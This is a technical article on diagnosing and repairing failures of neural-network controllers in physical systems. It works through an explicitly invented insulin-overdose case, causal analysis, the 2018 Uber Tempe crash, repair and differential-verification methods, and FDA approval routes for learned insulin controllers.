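Both methods need parts with separate jobs. In ordinary software, engineers can split "the controller orders an overdose" into smaller faults, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing check. In a network, the next level down is the weights, and nearly all of them contribute to every dose. The small dosing network described earlier gives 1.48 units per hour when glucose is 40 mg/dL above target and rising by 5. Suppose the right dose was 1.0. Any one of these changes would have produced it:

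- lowering the weight on glucose in h1 from 0.5 to 0.2
- lowering the weight on the rise in h1 from 0.3 to 0.06
- lowering the constant in h1 from −1 to −2.2
- lowering the weight on h1 in the dose formula from 0.4 to 0.208

By the usual test, all four numbers caused the overdose, because changing any one of them would have prevented it, and nothing identifies one of them as the mistake. The changes would also affect other doses differently. If glucose were at the same level but not rising, the first change would cut the dose from 0.5 to 0.1 units per hour, and the second would leave it at 0.5.

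Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, later developed a method of accident analysis that doesn't depend on finding a broken part. Investigators examine every level of control, from the software to the operators, managers and regulators, and ask what each should have done to keep the system safe and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. The method suits learned controllers because a network can be one of many contributors to a failure. Bulusu attributes many failures of computer-controlled physical systems to unforeseen interactions. For example, a controller may be provably stable at one sampling rate, but an overrunning task in the operating system may make it run more slowly than that.

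### An invented overdose

This case and its numbers are invented. A man with type 1 diabetes falls asleep on his glucose sensor, and the pressure makes its reading drop to 75 mg/dL while his glucose stays at 130. When he rolls over at 3 a.m., the reading returns to 130 within 15 minutes. His learned controller, which has to recognise meals from glucose readings alone, delivers 2.5 units of insulin. Each unit lowers his glucose by 40 mg/dL, so it falls to about 30, and he has a seizure.

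The investigators first replay the event, then replace components to locate the fault and vary the inputs to see what the dose depended on. Next, they trace the controller's response to the training data or objective, and finally they examine the network's internal workings.

Replaying the recorded readings with the controller's stored memory gives 2.5 units again, so a flipped bit or a race condition is unlikely. The pump's log shows that the pump delivered the dose the controller commanded.

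Next, the investigators replace one component at a time. The network learned by imitating a conventional controller that was given data on every meal, so they can run that controller in its place on the same night. They also replace the original guard, which only capped each dose at 3 units, with the rule from the section on guards, which limits a dose by how far glucose can safely fall.

| What they substitute | Dose (units) | Resulting glucose (mg/dL) |
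|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 30 |
| Conventional controller, told there was no meal | 0.3 | 118 |
| Sensor readings without the false drop | 0.1 | 126 |
| Guard that limits the fall in glucose | 1.5 | 70 |

Any of the three substitutions would have prevented the seizure. The sensor, the network and the guard all contributed, and the manufacturer can choose which to change.

In a large plant, it can be hard to know which component to suspect first. In *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information*, Steude, Diedrich and colleagues (2025) trained a network on normal operation to flag subsystems that behave abnormally. A second program then uses a map of which subsystems can affect which others to trace the problem back to its likely origins. In simulations, the list of possible causes included the true one in 82% of cases, and the method narrowed the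 search in 73%. But the method looks for faults in the plant, and a learned controller that gives a bad command in an unusual situation may have no fault that such a method would recognise.

### When two causes were each enough

Investigators can change one feature of the readings at a time and see whether the dose changes, but in the invented case this gives a misleading answer. Unknown to the investigators, the network gives a meal dose if glucose rises by at least 20 mg/dL in five minutes or by at least 42 mg/dL in fifteen.

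| Readings over 15 minutes (mg/dL) | Largest five-minute rise | Total rise | Dose (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 90, 112, 130 (as recorded) | 22 | 55 | 2.5 |
| 75, 93, 112, 130 | 19 | 55 | 2.5 |
| 90, 90, 112, 130 | 22 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 90, 103, 117, 130 | 14 | 40 | 0.3 |

Removing either sign of a meal leaves the dose unchanged, so one-at-a-time testing would clear both of them.

*Causes and Explanations*, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, discusses a standard philosophical example of this problem. Two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match would have been enough to burn it down. Removing just one match would not have prevented the fire, so by a simple "but for" test neither match caused it.

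Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causation deals with such cases. In the version that Halpern set out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), a set of conditions is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. the conditions and the outcome both occurred
2. changing those conditions would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other facts as they actually were
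3. no smaller part of the set meets the second requirement.

In the forest fire example, the two matches together are the cause, and each match is part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) analyzes a similar fire and finds that only the pair counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's original definition counted each match as a cause by itself. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. Under either definition, the investigators should deal with both signs of a meal.

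The clause about holding other facts fixed handles cases where a backup would have caused the same harm. Suppose the network gives an overdose, and a second program would have given the same overdose five minutes later if the network had not. The patient would have been harmed even without the network's dose. But the second program actually delivered nothing. If we hold that fact fixed, removing the network's dose prevents the harm, so the network's dose is the cause.

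An actual cause explains one event and is not necessarily a root cause. The man overdosed partly because he rolled over at 3 a.m., but no manufacturer can stop people from moving in their sleep.

### Two studies of simulated crashes

Two 2026 papers by overlapping teams apply this theory to physical systems with learned controllers. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They collected 32 crashes and asked which obstacles explained each one. Their method treats the network as a black box. It removes obstacles and reruns the simulation to find the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash.

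They needed two rules that explaining a single prediction doesn't require. An obstacle can be part of the explanation only if the car's sensor detected it before the crash. A run counts as the same failure only if the car hits the same obstacle, because removing one obstacle may send the car into another.

Trying every combination guarantees the smallest explanation, but the number of runs doubles with each obstacle the car has sensed, so the paper offers a guided search. The search first removes random groups of obstacles and records which removals prevent the crash. An obstacle's "responsibility" is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group containing it whose removal prevented the crash. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and 1/2 if one other obstacle must be removed with it. The search then puts obstacles back on an empty track, highest score first, until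 the crash returns, and discards any that aren't needed to cause it. The table gives medians, with 200 random removals for the guided search.

| Obstacles on the track | Runs, every combination | Runs, guided search | Obstacles in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 3 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 3 |

The guided search needed more runs on the simpler tracks and about two-thirds fewer on the harder ones. It found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case.

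These explanations describe what was enough for the crash to happen, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definition is based on what would have prevented it. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on prevention may be better for explaining failures, and they plan to work on them.

Removing things is also a crude test for a controller that reads numbers. Investigators can't delete a glucose level, only change it, and the size of the change matters. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, move obstacles instead of removing them. They define responsibility as

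1 / (1 + d)

where d is the smallest change found that avoids the crash and involves that obstacle. In one of their examples, removing any of five obstacles prevents the crash, so all five score 1 under the older measure. Under the new one they score between 0.36 and 0.90, and the three highest scores belong to the three obstacles that are enough to reproduce the crash.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles each. They report that ranking by distance consistently needed fewer runs than the older ranking, often far fewer. Many crashes had more than one explanation. Ranking by distance also brought the relevant obstacles to the top sooner in 74 of 75 combinations of track and obstacle count, and tied with the older ranking in the other.

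Distance is useful in dosing because it reveals near misses. If a rise of 41 mg/dL would have produced no meal dose and the recorded rise was 43, the controller was reacting to a difference smaller than ordinary sensor error. But the responsibility score depends on the units. A change of 13 mg/dL gives a score of 0.07, while the same change expressed as 0.72 mmol/L gives 0.58. Investigators comparing glucose with an input such as time of day would have to scale each input first, perhaps by how much it normally varies.

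Neither paper tests a medical or industrial controller. Both also assume that a simulator can reproduce the crash exactly and that only the surroundings vary. Within those limits, a small dosing network is easier to analyze than a car. At the Virginia network's speed, a computer could test every combination of original and altered values in two hours of glucose readings, for a single dose, in less than seven hours. Simulating the patient for several hours after each change would take much longer.

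### Tracing the dose to its training

Once the investigators know that both signs of a meal set off the dose, they can ask where the network learned to respond to them. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a result. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes it as answering a what-if question about leaving an example out. The direct way is to retrain without the example, but *TUCO* (2026), a study of training data for robots, notes that doing this repeatedly is expensive. Influence functions estimate the answer instead:

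change in result ≈ (1/n) × (slope of the result) × (curvature of the training error)⁻¹ × (slope of the example's error)

Here n is the number of examples. The slopes and curvature describe how small changes in the weights affect the result and the errors.

The estimate can be poor for unusual examples. For instance, a controller with one weight, dose = w × x, might be trained on three examples with x values of 1, 2 and 4 and doses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.6. The third dose is twice what the first two would suggest. Training by least squares gives w = 0.352 and a dose of 1.41 at x = 4. The formula predicts that removing the third example would lower this dose to 1.26, but retraining without it gives 0.80. The predicted drop is only about a quarter of the true one because the third example had largely determined the fit. With thousands of similar examples, the formula and retraining would nearly agree,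 but a rare failure may well come from a region with few examples.

The best recent evidence on controllers comes from robots. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ran a robot controller repeatedly, scored each run +1 for success and −1 for failure, and estimated how much each human demonstration had influenced the actions in those runs. Demonstrations that mostly promoted actions in failed runs got low scores. They report that controllers trained on less than a third of the data, chosen by these scores, could match the best existing controllers on a simulated benchmark, and that gains were similar on real robots.

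This is good evidence that attribution can improve a training set, though it comes from the method's own developers. It is weaker evidence that attribution can trace one bad action to its origin, because the method averages over many runs, and retraining on a better selection can help even if many individual scores are wrong. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the error is smooth there, which is not strictly true of a ReLU network. Agia and colleagues use an approximation that they say handles this.

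Attribution also cannot identify missing examples, because it ranks only those in the training data. For the invented overdose, the highest-ranked examples are ordinary breakfasts, in which glucose rose steeply and the conventional controller correctly gave a meal dose. Deleting them would make the network worse. The simulations never included a patient sleeping on a sensor, so every steep rise in the training data followed a meal. The investigators find this gap by searching the data for a steep rise without a meal.

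The training objective, which was to minimise the average squared difference between the network's doses and the conventional controller's, also contributed. Suppose that one training dose in a million had come from a night like this one. An error of 2.2 units on that dose would add 0.000005 to the average. If the network's other doses typically differ by 0.03 units, the average is already about 0.0009, so the dangerous error raises it by roughly half a percent, and minimising the average does little to correct that error.

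The investigators can confirm their explanation by adding nights with a compressed sensor to the training data and retraining. They should retrain several times with the new nights and several times without them, because two networks trained on the same data can differ. Retraining is more reliable than an influence estimate, and it may be practical for a network of a few thousand weights.

### Looking inside the network

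While both hidden units in the small dosing network are on, its straight-line formula is

dose = 0.12 × x1 + 0.24 × x2 − 0.2

With x1 at 4 and x2 at 5, the rise in glucose contributes 1.2 units per hour and the glucose level only 0.48. An engineer can see from this how strongly the dose depends on each input. A larger network has too many such formulas to read one by one.

Interpretability researchers look for larger patterns in a network, such as "circuits". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes these as groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour. To test a suspected circuit, researchers switch off or alter its parts and see whether the behaviour changes. The review also describes work from the 1990s that represented recurrent networks as finite-state machines, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them. An engineer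 could check such a diagram in much the same way as ordinary control logic.

Most recent work of this kind concerns language models. Little evidence seems to exist on whether it reliably explains controllers for physical systems, so a manufacturer could not yet base a safety argument on it. Dosing networks are much smaller, which should make them easier to explain, but nobody appears to have tested this on a failure that harmed someone.

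In the invented case, the investigators find a hidden unit that switches on at either sign of a meal. When they force it to zero, the dose falls from 2.5 to 0.3 units. Doses for real meals also fall, so the unit detects meals and they can't simply remove it. The finding suggests other situations to test. For example, when a patient changes sensors, the new one may read 50 mg/dL higher than the old one, and the jump might switch the unit on as a meal would.

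### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one human operator supervising on board. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system recorded no sensor or software failures, and investigators used its log to reconstruct what it did.

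| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, as she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
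| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually |

The system detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The wrong label would not necessarily have been fatal, but every time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

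Three rules then limited the braking. The system waited one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It did not brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision, even though hard braking would have reduced the impact speed. It also limited how quickly braking force could build up. The car hit her at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that each rule alone was enough to keep the impact above 30 mph. With all three rules changed as Uber later changed them, the car would have been going 20 to 25 mph if she was still in its path. As with the two matches, an investigator who changed the rules one at a time would have found that none of them mattered much.

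Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the car would stop in time or slow down considerably.

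The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators among the contributing causes. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one several months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the video that would have revealed distracted operators. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

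The investigation included running a replay, substituting a different braking system, and varying the inputs. Neither the findings nor the list of technical corrections mentions training data or weights. The NTSB did not explain why the software misclassified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. It treated such mistakes as expected in a system under development, and asked why one could lead to a death.

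After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and kept Volvo's braking system on. It also put a second person back in the car and monitored operators' attention. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But the new software also recognised her as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show how much the other changes would have helped alone.

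### Whether an unexplained failure can be corrected

The Tempe case is evidence that a learned controller's failure can sometimes be corrected without knowing why the network produced it, although critics of these controllers sometimes argue otherwise. Uber removed several causes of the death without any published explanation of the classifier's mistakes, and most of these changes would also help if the classifier made a different mistake.

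The claim confuses knowing which conditions trigger a failure with knowing why the network responds to them as it does. In the invented overdose, the trigger is a steep rise in the readings without a meal. The network responds as if there had been a meal because every steep rise in training followed food. The manufacturer needs to know only the trigger to add a guard that refuses a large dose when a sudden drop in the readings came just before the rise. It can then test the guard on the recorded night, and on ordinary meals to check that it doesn't block necessary insulin.

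A fix must cover the full range of triggers, though, and one accident reveals only one of them. If the investigators had noticed only the 55 mg/dL rise in 15 minutes, their guard might have missed the sharp five-minute rise that could also trigger a large dose. A network verifier can prove that, with the guard in place, no history within stated limits produces a large dose. This proof requires a specification, but not an explanation of how the network works.

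Knowing why the controller failed helps most in finding triggers that nobody has seen yet. The investigators found the sensor changes through the meal detector, and would not have thought to look for them from the recorded night. Knowing the reason also helps when the triggers are so scattered that no simple rule covers them. In that case, the manufacturer can still replace the network with a conventional controller across a whole range of conditions, with some loss of performance.

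Retraining cannot fix some failures. Suppose that a compressed glucose sensor and a real breakfast produce exactly the same readings. A network that receives only those readings must give the same dose in both cases. The manufacturer would have to add another input, such as a second sensor or a button that the patient presses before eating, or accept smaller automatic doses for meals.

The claim is more persuasive when nobody can establish what triggered a failure, as with the Therac-25 overdose at Hamilton. AECL's engineers could read the machine's ordinary source code line by line, but they did not know which conditions to look for.

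## Correcting the controller without creating new faults

Once investigators know what triggers a failure, the manufacturer has to change the controller, and a change that removes one fault can create others. Suppose a controller has a single weight and computes y = 2x. At x = 1 it gives 2, but a safety rule allows at most 1.5 there. At x = 4 it correctly gives 8. Lowering the weight to 1.5 fixes the first output but reduces the second to 6. A real network has thousands of weights, so some combination of changes may satisfy both requirements, but most weights still affect the output on many inputs.

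The manufacturer can retrain the network, calculate new weights that provably fix the failure, add a rule outside the network, or go back to an earlier version.

### Retraining with the failures added

Counterexample-guided retraining is similar to how the spacecraft-docking controller was trained. Developers add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data, with the correct outputs, and retrain the controller until the verifier finds no more. The final check then guarantees that the controller meets the specification over the whole range searched, but the process may never finish.

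Suppose the one-weight controller trains by least squares on the correct output of 8 at x = 4, plus k copies of the corrected example, 1.5 at x = 1. The resulting weight is

w = (32 + 1.5k) / (16 + k) = 1.5 + 8 / (16 + k)

The weight is 1.97 with one copy and 1.57 with 100. It never reaches 1.5, so the verifier always finds the same counterexample. If the developers ask for 1.4 instead of 1.5, the process ends after 80 copies, but the output at x = 4 is then 6 again. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the process always ends for some simpler models and can run forever in a more general setting, but it does not settle the question for neural networks.

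Retraining guarantees nothing about inputs outside the specification. An update can improve a model on average and still make it wrong where the old version was right, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls a negative flip. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) measured such flips for 16 repair methods on image classifiers. One retraining method left a classifier's accuracy within half a percentage point of its old value, yet the new version got 12.45% of the test images wrong that the old one had got right. No method gave the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving the other properties the study measured, and the methods worked less well on larger models.

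Controllers can change just as quickly. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that, in a typical run of one reinforcement-learning method on Atari games, a single training step changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. Those controllers choose among a few actions, and when two actions have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can switch the choice, whereas a dose would usually change more smoothly.

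Developers can protect behaviour that already works while they repair a controller. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divided a system's starting states into regions and used a verifier to find those from which the controller provably succeeds. Their program then made random changes to the controller's weights, with a penalty that kept it from causing failures in those regions. It preserved them all and repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for a simulated underwater vehicle, but only 23.5% for a hill-climbing car. The method does not protect regions where the old controller worked but the verifier could not prove it.

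### Calculating a repair

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduced a way to calculate the new weights. The main difficulty is that a weight in a ReLU network both sets how steeply the output changes while a unit is on and helps determine which inputs switch the unit on.

The small dosing network gives 0.5 units per hour when glucose is 40 mg/dL above target and steady. Lowering the weight on glucose in h1 from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the dose by 0.16, and lowering it to 0.3 cuts another 0.16. Lowering it to 0.2 cuts only 0.08 more, because h1 switches off partway through that change. In a network with many units, these switches make the effect of changing a weight very hard to calculate.

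Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the breaks by using two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and only determines which units are on. The other computes the output, and the repair changes only this copy. For any given input, the output then depends linearly on changes to a single layer of weights. A linear program can find the smallest change to that layer that corrects every listed input, or prove that no such change exists. The method can also repair a region with infinitely many points by dividing it into pieces in which the network follows one linear formula and correcting the corners of each piece.

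The repair method was tested on an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters that broke one of its safety rules. The repair covered ten flat slices through the network's five-dimensional input range. The method was compared with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on a small set of failures.

| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the ten slices | None, by proof | 181 in a sample that had 3 before |
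| Correct points that became wrong, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Counterexamples on other slices still wrong, out of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
| Time | 21 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes |

The repaired network still breaks the safety rule on the 290 remaining counterexamples because the proof covers only the ten slices. The zero in the second row comes from testing, not proof, and by the 3/n formula it rules out only new error rates above about one in 1,800 for points of the kind sampled.

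The smallest change in weights is also not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier with 727,626 parameters so that it recognised 752 difficult photographs, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning reduced it by 13 to 15 points. A later method for language models, *WARP* (2026), guarantees the output on a list of repaired examples and on a second list of protected ones. Larger repair lists still reduced general accuracy by 5% to 10%, and without the protected list, general accuracy fell to almost zero.

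*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet its specification over a whole region. Deciding this looks harder than verification, because checking even one proposed set of weights means verifying the network again. Repair tools tend to calculate exact weights, then round them, so developers need to verify the rounded network.

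### Adding a rule or going back

A rule outside the network, a kind of runtime guard, can override the output in the failing region without changing the weights. For the one-weight controller, the rule might cap the output at 1.5 whenever x is between 0.9 and 1.1. This guarantees that the output stays within the limit throughout that range, and the output at x = 4 is still 8. But as x rises past 0.9, the output drops from 1.8 to 1.5. If x were glucose, the patient would get less insulin just as they needed more. Lu and colleagues also note that the error stays in the network, so it returns if someone reuses the network without the rule.

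*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, a method that places such corrections automatically. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one command in each. ReachECO follows the reachable set forwards until it finds a possible violation, then looks for a different command that avoids it. If none exists, it goes back a step and tries again, because a car about to hit something may have needed to brake several seconds earlier. It leaves the commands in all other cells unchanged. Any repaired controller it returns is proved safe for the stated period, but it sometimes returns "unknown" instead.

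In a cruise-control test, these corrections changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, compared with 48% and 97% for two kinds of retraining. However, the 48% figure was for a different type of network, and the average size of the change was the same as with ReachECO. In a test with a simulated car, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. Changing 39 cells was enough for a proof, though some of those changes may have been unnecessary because the verifier's bounds are cautious. All the test systems had few state variables.

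A local correction can still affect behaviour elsewhere. If a rule blocks a dose at 3 a.m., the patient's glucose is higher at breakfast, and the unchanged network may then receive readings it has never had. ReachECO therefore repeats its analysis after every change, from the earliest step the change affects.

The safety proof, such as a barrier function, may need repair too. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a method that updates a controller and its barrier function only around a new obstacle. For one obstacle, this took 68 seconds, compared with 1,516 seconds for retraining both from scratch. For four other obstacles in the same test, retraining appears to have failed, while local repair took about 14 seconds each.

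Going back to the previous version restores all of its behaviour, including its faults. This is a good option if the failure first appeared with an update, which investigators can check by running the old version on the recorded inputs. The old version's operating record is weaker evidence if the manufacturer has since changed the glucose sensor.

### Bounding the difference between two versions

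Differential verification compares an old network with a new one over a whole range of inputs. The goal is to prove that

|new(x) − old(x)| < ε for every x in the range

where ε is a margin that the developer chooses. The obvious method is to bound each network's output separately, but this gives poor results. The small dosing network's output ranges from 0.1 to 3.4 units per hour. If the tool compares the network with an exact copy of itself and uses only these ranges, it can conclude only that the two doses differ by at most 3.3. *ReluDiff* (2020) therefore tracks the difference itself through the layers. If a unit has value h in the old network and h' in the new one, and the weights on it are w and w', its contribution to the next layer changes by

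w' × (h' − h) + (w' − w) × h

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. If the networks are identical, both terms are zero at every layer.

Suppose an update lowers the weight on glucose in h1 from 0.5 to 0.48. Since x1 is at most 10 everywhere in the box, the sum inside h1 falls by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h1 also falls by at most 0.2, and the dose falls by at most 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08 units per hour. The update never raises the dose, so the old proof that the dose stays below 4 still applies.

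In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use zonotopes to track the difference between two networks. They tested their tool, VeryDiff, by comparing the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks with versions that had some weights removed. VeryDiff proved that the outputs stayed within the margin in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN and 110 for Marabou. On networks that read handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN 175, though many of these cases covered only small changes to individual images. α,β-CROWN was better at finding digit inputs on which the two versions differed too much.

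Comparing two versions of the miniature AIDANET network therefore looks feasible too. VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same number of layers, and its advantage shrinks as the difference between their weights grows. It should suit light fine-tuning better than retraining from new random weights, which can produce a network with similar behaviour but completely different weights. A tool can sometimes also reuse parts of the old network's safety proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) found this worked well after rounding the weights and less well after removing some of them.

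Like a rounding error, a small difference in output can reverse a decision, such as whether a meal detector triggers a dose. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the differences between two networks did not help prove that they always make the same decision, but it did help prove the weaker property that they agree wherever the old network's confidence is above a chosen level.

After a repair, the developer could use a verifier to prove that the controller obeys the new limit in the failing region, and differential verification to prove that the dose has barely changed everywhere else. The developer should compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, because ten updates that each change the dose by up to 0.05 units per hour could move it as much as 0.5 units per hour from the dose tested in the clinical trial.

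### Small differences in a closed loop

A margin that looks harmless for one dose can matter overnight. An extra 0.05 units per hour adds up to 0.4 units in eight hours, which would lower glucose by 16 mg/dL in a patient whose level falls 40 mg/dL per unit. The controller would normally correct for some of this as glucose fell, so the actual drop depends on how the whole loop responds.

Let ε be the largest difference between the two controllers' outputs, and let b be the most that one unit of output can move the plant's state in one step. Let L be the most by which the old closed loop can multiply a gap between two states in one step. After n steps, the gap between the old and new systems is at most

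b × ε × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

or b × ε × n if L is exactly 1. The table uses ε = 0.05 and b = 1.

| L | Largest gap after 10 steps | Largest gap after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 58 |

If the loop shrinks gaps, the total stays bounded however long the system runs. If the loop can enlarge them, the bound soon grows too large to be useful, although the real gap may be much smaller.

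Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use a formula of this kind to design a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. They treat the difference between a network and the model predictive controller it imitates as a disturbance, and tighten the controller's limits in advance to allow for it. The original controller's proofs of safety and stability then also hold for any network that stays within ε of it. A manufacturer that left such a margin could update the network without a new closed-loop proof, as long as the new version stayed within ε of the same original. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) instead directly bounds the difference between the outputs of two closed loops.

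These arguments require a bound over every state the system might reach, which is much stronger than an average over recorded data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, even when the plant and the teacher's closed loop are both stable, a network can closely match its teacher on the states the teacher visits yet drift away from it exponentially fast once in control.

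### Evidence that a fault is gone

A new version can pass a replay of the recorded failure and still fail on other inputs. In the invented overdose, the retrained network might have learned to ignore every steep rise in glucose between midnight and 5 a.m. It would give the right dose on the recorded night but fail to dose for a meal eaten at 2 a.m. It might also have learned to require a larger rise before giving a meal dose. It could then still give an overdose if a patient's sensor reading dropped further before rising again.

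To claim that the fault is gone, whatever the law also requires, the developer would need:

- a replay in which the old version repeats the overdose and the new one does not, with the same stored memory and on the pump's own hardware
- a proof that no sudden drop and recovery in the readings, within stated limits, leads to a large dose, covering the rounded network and its guard as installed
- a bound on how far the dose has changed for all other readings, with clinicians reviewing every region where the change exceeds the margin
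- a case-by-case comparison on recorded meals, nights and earlier failures, listing everything the old version got right and the new one gets wrong
- a new analysis of the closed loop, or at least new simulations, because different doses lead to different glucose levels later

The proofs depend on describing the trigger correctly, so the developer also has to watch for the failure while the corrected controller is in use. If the old version overdosed someone on one patient-night in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 patient-nights without another overdose to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. A new fault that occurs once in a million patient-nights would probably not show up in that time.

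## Approving learned dosing controllers as medical devices

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a learned insulin controller in the United States. No company appears to have obtained it for a neural network that sets the dose, so we have to infer the route from the one conventional controllers have taken. Much of what the FDA asks for is evidence about the whole device, which a company could supply for a device that uses a network. The software standards fit networks less well, because they are written for programs that designers split into parts whose purposes they can explain.

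### The device class and its special controls

US law puts medical devices into three classes. A new kind of device goes into class III, the strictest, unless FDA decides that lighter rules are enough. In July 2019 the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care asked for such a decision on Control-IQ, the conventional algorithm from the University of Virginia. FDA agreed that December and created a class II device type, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller", for software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a connected pump. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the conditions such devices must meet.

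Later controllers of this type can use a shorter procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm this way in December 2025, according to Innolitics' *FDA 510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025).

A neural network would have the same purpose as these controllers but use different technology. The 510(k) procedure allows that only if the technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A maker could argue that a network trained to imitate a model predictive controller raises the same questions as the original. FDA could answer that two networks with equal test scores may behave differently on unusual nights, a concern that doesn't arise with a written formula. FDA does not seem to have ruled on this publicly for insulin. If it rejected the argument, the maker would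 have to request a new classification or seek full class III approval.

Class II controllers must meet "special controls", which are conditions specific to the device type. The table lists the ones that matter most for a learned controller.

| What FDA requires | Could a neural network meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clinical data covering every use on the label | Yes, for the set of weights tested |
| An analysis tracing every hazard to a validated control | Yes, if the control is a guard or a proven limit |
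| Safe operation when incoming data fall outside the specified bounds | Yes, with ordinary code that checks the readings first |
| Safe treatment when the sensor or pump loses its connection | Yes, with a conventional fallback |
| A stored record of critical events | Yes, but the minimum record is too thin for a replay |

The tracing requirement links hazards to controls, and controls to tests of the finished design, so it does not require readable code. For the hypothetical overdose in the section on root causes, the hazard would be a large dose after a false drop in the readings. The control would be a guard that limits how far glucose can fall, and the evidence would be a proof about the guard and a replay of the night. Nobody has to identify which weights produced the dose. However, the analysis covers only hazards that someone has listed, and a network may respond to triggers that nobody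 thought of.

Omnipod 5 has a conventional fallback for lost sensor data. Innolitics reports that after 20 minutes without data, the system delivers no more than the preprogrammed background insulin until valid readings return. A learned controller could use the same fallback unchanged.

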